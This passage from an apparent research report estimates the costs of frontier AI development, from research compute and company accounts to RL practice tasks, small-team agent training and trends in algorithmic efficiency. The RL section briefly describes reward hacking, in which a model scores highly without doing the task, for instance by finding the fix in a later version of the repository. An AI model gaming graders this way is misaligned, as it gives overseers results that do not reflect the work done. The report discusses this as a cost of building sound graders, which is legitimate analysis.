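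The cost of the most expensive training run has therefore probably passed $1 billion, roughly when Cottier and colleagues predicted, and may be several times that. The evidence is indirect, and each step of the estimate could be off by a factor of two or more.

### Why the final run understates the cost

Companies pay for experiments and synthetic data before a final training run, and they also pay to train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' research compute spending went to the final runs of released models. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, had to publish their accounts to list their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

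| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

OpenAI spent about $10 on research compute in total for every dollar it spent on final training runs, Z.ai about $8 and MiniMax about $4.40. A developer that budgeted only for the final run would run out of money long before it had a comparable model, unless it could avoid most of the experiments.

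The research totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their prospectuses, but neither company published the cost of its final training runs. Denain and Wu worked out the training compute of each released model, using published details where they could, and converted it into dollars with the formula from the worked example. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times, each time drawing a different utilisation and chip price from a plausible range. They applied each draw to all the models because they regard utilisation and chip price as market conditions at the time. If the true chip price was higher than they assumed, their cost estimates are too low for every model, and the errors do not cancel out. They also assumed that companies spend research money about three months before releasing the models it pays for.

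These estimates have wide error bars. MiniMax published too little about its video model, Hailuo 02, to determine what it cost. Denain and Wu put the cost between $5 million and $51 million with 90% confidence, and their central estimate of $18 million is a large part of the company's total. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share for final runs falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. If anything, that figure is too low, because the research total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo.

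MiniMax's research total is also uncertain. In a separate breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI gives $142 million for only the first nine months of 2025, almost exactly what Denain and Wu give for 12 months. If the nine-month period is correct, a full year's research cost more, and final runs took a smaller share of the total. Z.ai's total counts only the computing it bought from other companies, not the hardware it owns, which would also make the true share smaller.

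All three shares measure spending, and the corresponding shares of computation are probably higher. A final run keeps its chips busy almost continuously, while experiments lose time to failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. Suppose a company spends 10% of its money on final runs at 30% utilisation and the rest on research at 15%. The final runs then account for about 18% of the operations performed, so multiplying a released model's FLOP by ten would overestimate the total computation behind it.

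A fast-growing company's accounts also overstate the cost of its current models, because part of each year's research goes towards later, larger ones. OpenAI's compute spending has been roughly tripling each year. At that rate, shifting the period counted another three months earlier would cut the research total by about a quarter and raise the final runs' share from 9.6% to nearly 13%.

Even so, the results suggest that older cost models allowed too little for research. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, based mainly on GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM, which date from 2020 to 2022. The newer multiples of 4.4 to 10 are higher partly because they include basic research and abandoned models, and because they measure dollars rather than compute. But the gap is large enough that the fuller estimate for GPT-4 may well be too low.

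### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026 and added its third-quarter results on 2 November. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the three months to September. Compute and infrastructure made up $9.863 billion of those expenses, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. Anthropic spent $433 million on them in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts growth in this spending at fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

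The total covers both research and serving customers, and an outsider who wants only the cost of building models has to separate the two. Epoch AI attempted this for 2025, using figures that the news site The Information had reported, and set the result beside the accounts of the two Chinese companies:

| Millions of US dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
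|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other costs | included above | 86 | 48 |
| **Total expenses** | **9,700** | **314** | **312** |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

Research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative because it doesn't know exactly which accounting rules the reported figures follow. The later filing supports their general size. Sacra puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025, and spending was rising fast enough that a full-year total of about $6.8 billion is plausible.

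If research still took 60% in the third quarter of 2026, it came to about $5.9 billion, more than OpenAI spent on research compute in all of 2024. The actual amount may be smaller, because Anthropic's revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, and serving customers could have taken a growing share of the computing power.

In the filing, Anthropic attributed its $567 million operating loss mainly to $5 billion of compute bought at short notice, along with $2 billion in charges for matching donations. In a passage quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company said that such compute "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute procured under our multi-year commitments". About half of its compute bill that quarter was therefore at the higher price. A new developer without the credit to sign a multi-year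 contract would have to pay something like that price for all its compute.

Anthropic's future commitments are far larger than its present spending. By early November it had agreed to pay about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, including about $121.3 billion to Google for cloud services. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, $447.5 billion in total by the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045. The first year's payments are about 1.8 times what Anthropic would spend on compute in a year at its third-quarter rate.

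Such totals, which news reports sometimes present as the price of building advanced AI, are closer to the price of running a very large business that also builds it. The commitments cover nearly two decades and many generations of models, and much of the computing power will be used to answer customers' requests. Anthropic held $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, less than a fifth of what it has agreed to pay, so it will need revenue or new investors for most of the remainder.

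OpenAI has not published accounts of this kind, but it has disclosed the electrical capacity of its computing fleet, which grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the fleet was then equal to about 1.7 million H100s. OpenAI has committed $50 billion to compute for 2026, about three times its 2025 budget, which was therefore roughly $17 billion. Research and serving customers each took about half of the 2025 budget. The same split in 2026 would put research compute at $25 billion, five times the amount in 2024.

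Building a model of fixed ability costs little compared with these budgets. The example run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 0.3% of OpenAI's end-of-2025 fleet for three months. The frontier companies spend most of their research money on finding the next improvement and testing it at scale, which few others could do at the same pace. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI each had the equivalent of 600,000 to 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025, although its range for DeepMind alone is one million to 2.5 million.

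OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of this hardware from cloud companies, so they did not have to pay the full purchase price that Cottier and colleagues calculated for GPT-4's chips. The need to buy chips is therefore less of a barrier to entry than that calculation implies. But a newcomer still has to persuade a cloud company to reserve thousands of connected chips for it, and Anthropic's commitments show how much of the future supply the leaders are reserving.

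### The budgets of smaller developers

MiniMax and Z.ai provide the closest thing to a documented full budget for a small company that trains large models. At the rates in the table, MiniMax was spending about $420 million a year in total and Z.ai about $620 million. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, 16 to 23 times as much. Over 12 months, each of the two smaller companies spent around $30 million on final training runs for several models. Most of their spending went on staff, sales, serving customers and research compute that led to no release.

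About a quarter of what the two companies spent on research compute and staff went to staff. That share is below the 29–49% that Cottier and colleagues found for development of the earlier models, even though it includes people who do no research. Those estimates used American salaries, which may explain part of the difference.

A non-profit can develop models for less. Renting the 13.2 million chip-hours used for the whole Olmo 3 series would cost at most about $26 million at $2 an hour, excluding salaries. An organisation can therefore carry out every stage of development for tens of millions of dollars in compute if it accepts a smaller model (the largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters) and has no customers to serve.

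The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai may not show the cost of building from scratch, because either company may have trained on another developer's outputs. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on them. They also mention a test in which Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude, but they give this little weight because a model can learn this from AI-written text on the internet.

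The companies also differ in how much of their spending their revenue covers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned 97 cents for every dollar of operating expenses, up from 46 cents in 2025. MiniMax earned 17 cents in the period shown in the table, and Z.ai 9 cents. Customers now cover nearly all of Anthropic's research bill, while a small developer has to raise almost the whole amount from investors or a government, so the same training cost can be much harder for it to pay.

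### What a developer with the recipe would pay

Company accounts record what developers chose to spend, which may be far more than the minimum. Much of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024 went on experiments to find out which ideas work. A later developer could skip many of these if it already knew the network design, the data mixture and the settings for each stage of training. It might pay as little as $480 million, the cost of the final runs, if it could skip every experiment, or as much as the full $5 billion if it had to rediscover everything. The accounts do not show where in this tenfold range a real follower would fall.

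SmolLM3 extended an existing recipe, but its tests and debugging still took 58% as much computing time as its main run. Applied to OpenAI's final runs, that proportion would give about $760 million, much nearer the bottom of the range than the top. But SmolLM3 has only three billion parameters, and the figure covers only pre-training. A fault that delays a small team by a few days could be far more expensive on tens of thousands of chips.

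Companies behind the frontier ought to provide a better test. If they can learn from the leaders through papers, rumours, former employees or the leaders' own models, they should need fewer experiments, and final training runs should take a larger share of their research spending. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% doesn't, because it is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the result inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are wide.

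Data from more companies would improve the test, but the ratio would still be ambiguous. A follower may run many experiments because it lacks the recipe or because it has the recipe and is trying to improve on it, and Z.ai's share would look the same in either case. A company that copied well could also spend the money it saved on research for its next model, and its accounts would then show no saving.

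A developer can also have only part of a recipe. A published paper can give the size of a network and the number of training tokens, but much of the skill of keeping a large run stable stays with the people who have done it before. A newcomer may have to pay those people very well, and that expense is counted under staff instead of compute. Outsiders could measure the value of a recipe directly if a developer with full access to one trained the same model again and published all its costs, including those of failures. Company accounts cannot replace this experiment because they combine many projects in one annual total.

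## What it costs to train a model to act as an agent

Outsiders can estimate the cost of training a model to act as an agent by working out how much one practice task costs to create and how much computing power a model uses to learn from it. Both depend on how reinforcement learning (RL) works.

### One step of training

Each training task needs an environment for the model to work in and a grader to score the result. If the task is to fix a bug, the environment is usually a sealed-off copy of a code repository, with tools for searching files, editing them and running commands. The grader is a set of automated tests that the model can't see.

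*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) describes how the parts work together. One group of chips runs the model, which attempts the same task several times, usually 8 or 16, each time in a fresh copy of the environment. The grader scores each attempt, for example with 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A second group of chips then adjusts the model's weights so that actions from the better attempts become more likely and actions from the worse ones less likely. The first group receives the new weights, and the next step begins.

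The most common open method, Group-Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

**advantage = the attempt's score − the average score of the group**

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure one of −0.25, so the model shifts towards what it did in the successful attempts. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task even though the developer has paid for eight attempts.

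If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that n attempts include both successes and failures is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a task that the model solves 2% of the time, that chance is only 15% with eight attempts, but 73% with 64. A model can therefore still learn from hard tasks, but it needs many more attempts. Developers also have to keep adding harder tasks, because the old ones become too easy as the model improves.

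Chen and colleagues ran experiments that wasted much of their computing power. They trained GLM-5, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on 256 H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory), using tasks that were too easy. On average, the model succeeded in every attempt at 55% of the problems, and the chips that update the weights spent 74% of their time waiting. In a run with a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, the main problem was slow attempts. The system discarded 60% of the attempts it started, and these chips reached only 10.5% utilisation, within the 5–20% range that Denain and Wu give for RL.

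### What practice tasks cost

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from RL environment start-ups, leading AI companies and newer AI labs for an article that Epoch AI published in January 2026. Several said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but that is rare.

The environment can add to the cost of each task. A coding environment often holds a single task, because copying a repository is cheap. A task that involves clicking through an application needs a working copy of it, but one copy can serve hundreds of tasks. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. If the $300,000 copy serves 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each.

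Two founders of environment companies independently said that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence. A small developer can save money by buying tasks that its competitors also use, but those tasks won't set its model apart.

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Spending $1 billion would be about a quarter of the roughly $4.1 billion that Anthropic's research compute cost in 2025. All these prices are rough, because the market is mostly private and some of the people who quoted them sell the product.

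Interviewees said quality control was the main limit on producing more tasks. They found it easier to hire experts than to manage them and check their work. Their greatest concern was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by finding the fix in a later version of the repository. Making a grader resistant to this takes many rounds of testing.

Graders can also reject good work. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a public collection of about 2,400 coding tasks. Of the 2,001 tasks whose tests it judged, 55% had tests that rejected some correct fixes, in some cases because the tests required exact wording that was not in the bug report. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those that a nine-billion-parameter model never solved had this fault, compared with 20% of those it sometimes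 solved. A developer who sees a pass rate of zero may therefore conclude that a task is too hard when the grader is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues then trained that model on 512 original tasks and, separately, on 512 audited tasks of matched difficulty. Training on the original tasks raised its average score on two benchmarks by 1.4 percentage points, and training on the audited ones raised it by 3.9. They ran each version only three times, but every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on the originals. Simply dropping the tasks the model never solved did not help. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did most of the auditing, so quality control may become less of a bottleneck as models improve.

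### The computing power for one task

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated what a leading company spends on attempts at a single task. They began with xAI's price for the output of its Grok 4 model, $15 per million tokens, because a company that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell their output. They expected a typical attempt to reach 500,000 tokens within a year, and they assumed 64 attempts per task:

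**500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480**

Companies use the same task in several experiments and training runs. With five uses, the total is $2,400.

The number of tokens is the least certain part of the calculation. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues put the frontier average at about 100,000 tokens and extrapolated from fivefold annual growth. Five uses would cost $480 at 100,000 tokens and $4,800 at a million. The calculation also uses the price customers pay per token, which is probably more than it costs xAI to run the model, but it leaves out the weight updates. In the Qwen run by Chen and colleagues, one chip updated weights for every three that generated attempts.

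For 10,000 tasks, five uses come to $24 million. The price of the tasks themselves depends on quality and exclusivity. If the usual range of $200 to $2,000 is for shared licences, the totals are:

| Cost of 10,000 tasks | Cheapest tasks | Most expensive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts, with five uses per task | $24 million | $24 million |
| Shared tasks | $2 million | $20 million |
| **Total with shared tasks** | **$26 million** | **$44 million** |
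| Exclusive tasks, at four to five times the price | $8 million | $100 million |
| **Total with exclusive tasks** | **$32 million** | **$124 million** |

Leading companies don't publish how many tasks they use, so 10,000 is only an illustration. Even so, the lowest total is more than the $22 million cost of the example pre-training run of 10^25 FLOP. A budget that covered only pre-training would leave out much of an agent's cost.

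Erdil and colleagues wrote the article for Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks. They argue that a developer about to spend $2,400 on compute for a task would waste much of that money by paying only $100 for the task itself. The results from Zhang and colleagues support the general point that better tasks make better use of the same compute. But Mechanize benefits if developers believe they should buy expensive tasks. It also predicted that companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, and five months later the usual price was still lower than that. Barber and Denain cite the $2,400 figure too, but they took it from Mechanize, so it still rests on one company's assumptions.

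### Whether more reinforcement learning is worth its price

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, doubts that developers can keep improving models this way. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he argues that RL gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per unit of compute than pre-training does.

In pre-training, the model learns something from every token. Identifying one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. Once the model can predict most of the text, each token provides only about three bits of new information. RL with a pass-or-fail grader provides at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. An attempt of 10,000 tokens yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than late pre-training. Ord guesses that a task that takes a person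 an hour and a half takes a model about a million tokens, which widens the gap to around a millionfold.

The model gets a full bit per attempt only from tasks it solves half the time. A task it solves 2% of the time gives about 0.14 bits per attempt on average, and one it always or never solves gives none. Ord's argument uses information to describe the same problem that Cotra described using horizon length.

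Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. A grader can award partial credit, which carries more than one bit. Some information is also more valuable, since whether an attempt succeeded always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment rarely matters. Ord's best guess is that RL teaches narrow skills well but generalizes less than pre-training does.

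Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates what extra RL has achieved in practice. When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. One showed the effect of more RL compute, and the other showed the effect of letting the finished model think for longer, which uses more inference compute. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

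At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take about 4,000 times as much RL compute. Ord rounds this to 10,000, partly because a later chart shows o1 and its successor o3 going from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. By this estimate, matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more RL compute.

Companies could afford such increases while RL was a tiny part of training. If RL compute rises from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, the total grows by only 9%. But a chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 used about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. From there, a tenfold increase in RL compute makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord concluded in late 2025 that one or two more jumps might be possible before cheap gains from RL ran out, and that later progress would depend mostly on longer thinking, which costs money every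 time someone uses the model.

The small amount of information RL provides does not by itself explain why scores rise slowly as compute increases. If RL always gave a millionth as much information as pre-training, a developer would need far more compute to reach any given score, but each further tenfold increase in compute could still add as many points as it does in pre-training.

The slope falls only if RL becomes less informative as training continues, which can happen when attempts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times as much compute is enough for only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope. Ord has accepted that low information cannot explain the whole effect. A developer may be able to reduce the effect by limiting the length of attempts.

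Denain replied in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the 10,000-fold estimate rests on little data, mainly a few points on charts from one company, OpenAI, which had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small expense. In a separate study at a much smaller scale, a better training algorithm had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Better tasks have probably also improved the returns since o3.

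Denain also estimates, very roughly, that the cost of using a model to reach a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. The first company to build an agent for long tasks may pay heavily for each use, but a later one would pay much less. The real fall may be smaller than the estimate, because small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

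Progress has not slowed since Ord wrote, and METR's time horizons for software tasks are still doubling about every 3.6 months. This suggests that poor returns to RL, if real, have not yet stopped leading companies from building better agents. It doesn't show whether the 10,000-fold estimate was right, because outsiders can't separate the effects of RL, better base models and longer thinking.

### Agents trained for a few thousand dollars

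If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds roughly the same number of points, a small developer can get its first gains cheaply. Several small teams have done so by starting with an open-weight model. Many of them measure progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from 12 projects that people have checked to make sure they can be solved.

In July 2025, the cloud company Together AI and a group of open-source developers released the agent described in *DeepSWE* (Together AI, 2025). They applied RL to Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, using 4,500 tasks and 64 H100s for six days. Four months later, a team mainly from the University of California, Berkeley, got a similar result from the same model with about half the computing time (Cao, Li and colleagues, *SkyRL-Agent*, 2025). Much of the reduction came from preparing some environments while the model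 worked in others, which kept the chips about 90% busy while they generated attempts.

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) avoided RL altogether in *SERA*. Their team at the Allen Institute for AI had three researchers and 32 chips. They had a stronger open-weight model, GLM-4.6, make changes to real code, describe each change and then try to reproduce it from the description alone. They then trained Qwen3-32B to imitate the records of this work. They didn't need automated tests, because they found the model learned as much from unverified records as from verified ones, at least up to 7,400 examples. Correctness may matter more for stronger models.

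All three agents began as Qwen3-32B, and Shen and colleagues priced them at $2 per H100-hour:

| Agent | Method | H100-hours | Cost | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | RL | 9,180 | $18,360 | 23% | 42.2% |
| SkyRL-Agent | RL | 4,601 | $9,202 | 24.4% | 39.4% |
| SERA | Imitation of a stronger model | 960 | about $2,000 | 24.4% | 49.5% |

The comparison is approximate because the teams set different limits on how much text their models could process at once. SERA's score rises to 54.2% when its limit is doubled. SERA may also have cost somewhat more than $2,000. Shen and colleagues give $1,920 as the cost of matching DeepSWE, but a set of 16,000 examples from GLM-4.6 costs about $2,700.

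Returns diminished as spending rose. With a weaker teacher, Shen and colleagues reached 33.5% for $75, 38.9% for $280, 44.0% for $1,382 and 46.6% for $2,987. The score rose by about nine points with the first $75 and by fewer than three with the last $1,600.

DeepSWE also cost far less per task than the Mechanize example, about $4 compared with $2,400. It trained for about 200 steps of 512 attempts each, or roughly 102,000 attempts at 18 cents apiece. The model was smaller, its attempts were shorter, and it made about 23 attempts at each task instead of 320. At 18 cents per attempt, making 320 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks would still cost less than $600,000, so a small developer that bought its tasks at commercial prices would pay more for the tasks than for compute.

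Small teams have trained other kinds of agent for similar amounts. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes an agent that researches questions and writes reports. Training it cost about $1,700, compared with more than $30,000 for an earlier agent, DR Tulu. The developers graded each report against a detailed list of criteria, and the model reached competitive scores in 140 steps instead of 1,900. This supports Ord's caveat that a grader can supply more than one bit. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), one training run for an eight-billion-parameter agent took about three days on four H200s.

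Cao and colleagues trained their agent only on software tasks, but they report that it also got better at using a command line, researching questions online and operating websites. This is some evidence against Ord's guess that RL mainly produces narrow skills, although it comes from a single small model.

### What the small teams did not have to pay for

Together AI describes DeepSWE as trained "from scratch", meaning that the model learned through RL alone, without examples from a stronger model. It still started from Qwen3-32B's weights. Training Olmo 3.1, a model of the same size, took about 150 times as many chip-hours as DeepSWE's RL and would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. For a team that had to build such a base model itself, the $18,360 for RL would add less than 1% to the cost.

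Training could also be cheap because the base model, Qwen3-32B, could already read code, use tools and solve nearly a quarter of the benchmark's problems. A model that almost always failed would have produced groups of attempts with equal scores and learned very little. When Together AI tried two other collections of tasks, SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, the model often failed every attempt at a task and improved little. Shen and colleagues chose Qwen3 over the previous generation partly because it was better at using tools.

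The teams did not have to buy practice tasks either. DeepSWE and SkyRL-Agent both used R2E-Gym, a public collection that two members of the DeepSWE team had helped develop. At $200 to $2,000 each, 4,500 commercial tasks would cost $0.9 million to $9 million, or about 50 to 500 times as much as DeepSWE's computing time. Public tasks are probably simpler and less carefully checked than commercial ones, so the saving may be smaller. SERA also benefited from its teacher, GLM-4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model that somebody else had paid to train. Shen and colleagues expect a student model to exceed its teacher only slightly, so their method can't replace RL for training the most capable models.

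The published costs also leave out other expenses. Together AI's $18,360 covers only the H100s, but running 512 environments at once also required a cluster that could grow beyond 1,000 CPU cores. Together AI also tried RL on four versions of the model first trained on Claude's attempts, and none improved after 100 steps. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) gives costs of $24 to $108 for training small models on web and household tasks, but excludes discarded development runs. None of these figures includes salaries.

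Better base models have since outscored the models these runs produced. Qwen3.5-9B solved 57.2% of a 397-task subset of SWE-bench Verified before Zhang and colleagues trained it on the audited tasks, and 62.6% afterward. Even the first score is higher than DeepSWE's or SERA's after training, though the teams used different software to run their agents. Qwen3.5-9B is also less than a third of their size. Better training data has helped older models too. In Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview*, Qwen3-32B reached 59.4% after training on records from a collection of 258,000 attempts at coding tasks.

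Small teams can use each new base model for free as long as companies such as Alibaba keep releasing them. These teams' results are for fairly short tasks, and RL costs more as each attempt gets longer. The best public models can now often do a day's work, but no small team has shown that it can train an open-weight model to do the same for a few thousand dollars.

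## How fast the cost of a fixed level of ability falls, from trend studies

A developer that trains its own base model, unlike the team behind DeepSWE, has to pay for every operation at that year's price. Researchers have tracked both the price of computing and the number of operations needed, using the chips and models that companies have released. They know the price fairly well, but their estimates of how many operations better software saves differ by a factor of ten or more.

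### Cheaper chips

Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the total peak performance of the chips sold, across 24 types, by what buyers paid in inflation-adjusted dollars.

The growth was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then sped up to roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Existing chips hardly became cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. By the end of 2025, the GB300, a Blackwell chip, offered about 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. A developer therefore gets most of the saving only by switching to new chips.

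Some buyers do better or worse than the average rate, depending on the chip. Google's TPU v6e offered nearly six times the H100's performance per dollar, but Epoch AI values it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which is probably less than an outside customer would pay. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules, offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. The figures exclude the servers and networks around the chips.

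Most small developers rent their chips, and H100 rental prices rose by roughly 60% in the year to October 2026, according to two indices. SemiAnalysis links the chip shortage to demand for Anthropic's models, growing use of open models such as GLM and Kimi, and newly funded companies looking for chips. Cloud companies had sold out of on-demand capacity for every type of chip by the spring, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*.

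Advertised prices for the H100's generation changed less. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which covers 75 providers, the median price of chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. For chips released since 2024, it rose from $2.12 to $5.45, partly because more powerful models joined the listings. Only the oldest group of chips became cheaper. During a shortage, chip owners can keep the benefit of better hardware instead of passing it on to renters through lower prices.

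### Two ways to measure software progress

Software progress is harder to observe. Researchers infer it from released models, using each model's training compute, ability score and release date. Companies often keep training compute secret, and most benchmarks are useful for only a few years before models reach the top scores.

The simpler method fits a line to the compute needed for each fixed level of ability. A researcher picks a benchmark score, then finds the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. On a chart of compute against release date, the line through these models slopes down. If the lowest compute is 10^25 FLOP one year and 10^24 FLOP the next, the compute needed has fallen tenfold in a year. This yearly fall in the compute needed to match an ability that some model has already reached is called catch-up progress. It includes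 any help that later developers got from earlier models, such as training on their outputs.

The other method fits one equation to many models at once. A common version is:

**ability = k × log₁₀(training compute) + software quality**

k is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds when the software stays the same. Suppose k is 20, and a year of better software adds 10 points at constant compute. That has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(10/20), or about 3.2. If k is 10, the same 10 points are equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. A modest error in k can therefore change the estimate several-fold.

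### Estimates from 2020 to 2025

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made the best-known early estimate in 2020, using image classifiers. They found that matching AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than the original had used. The compute needed therefore fell about 1.7-fold a year, or by half every 16 months. Cotra relied on this study.

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. This became the standard figure, but it was always imprecise. A later calculation with updated data gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The estimate also leaves out post-training, and its data end before the first reasoning models.

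Two studies in 2025 used newer models. Ho and other colleagues measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and got a central estimate of sixfold a year. To find k, they needed models that one developer had trained in much the same way at different sizes, and they had only 12, all from Meta's Llama series. Two other methods in the same study gave tenfold and 20-fold. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated threefold, with a range of 2 to 40.

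### The catch-up study of December 2025

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, arrived at much higher figures. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate between 2023 and 2025 at 16-fold to 60-fold. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and ability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at that time averaged ten benchmarks. The main analysis covers 80 models and fits a line at every fifth point of the index. Seven of the levels show how much the results vary:

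| Index score | Models at or above it | Record-holders on the line | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70-fold |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6-fold |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16-fold |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
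| 50 | 10 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1-fold |

The line at 20 is the most reliable because it has the most record-holders and covers more than two years. It begins with the original GPT-4, which scored 21.5, so it roughly tracks the compute needed to match that model. At 8.6-fold a year, this compute fell about 150-fold between March 2023 and July 2025.

The 30,000-fold figure comes from a trend line only seven months long, which starts in February 2025 with the exceptionally large training run of xAI's Grok-3. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. The gap arose because the two companies used different amounts of compute to reach a similar score, not because training became ten times more efficient in a week. Extrapolating such differences from a short period to a full year gives absurd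 rates. For example, Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and used about a fifth of the compute, which implies a 244-million-fold fall in a year.

Scher's higher headline figure, 57-fold before rounding, is a weighted average of the lines, with weights chosen by judgement. The lower figure is their median. Leaving out the line at 45 cuts the weighted average to about 25-fold but leaves the median close to 16-fold, so the median is the better summary. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% confidence interval of 2 to 200.

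As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or one-eleventh as much, and did better on the benchmarks. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it produced about seven times as many tokens on the index's tests, and running them cost roughly $38 instead of $3.40. The two base models, which lack this extra reasoning and other post-training, were about equal. Alibaba also trained the smaller model on outputs from larger Qwen models, so a developer starting from scratch could not have saved as much.

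### Ho's estimate of tenfold a year

In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess was that the total training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, including post-training, falls tenfold a year. His 80% credible interval was twofold to fiftyfold. Ho presented the estimate as a judgement that might change from day to day.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Range |
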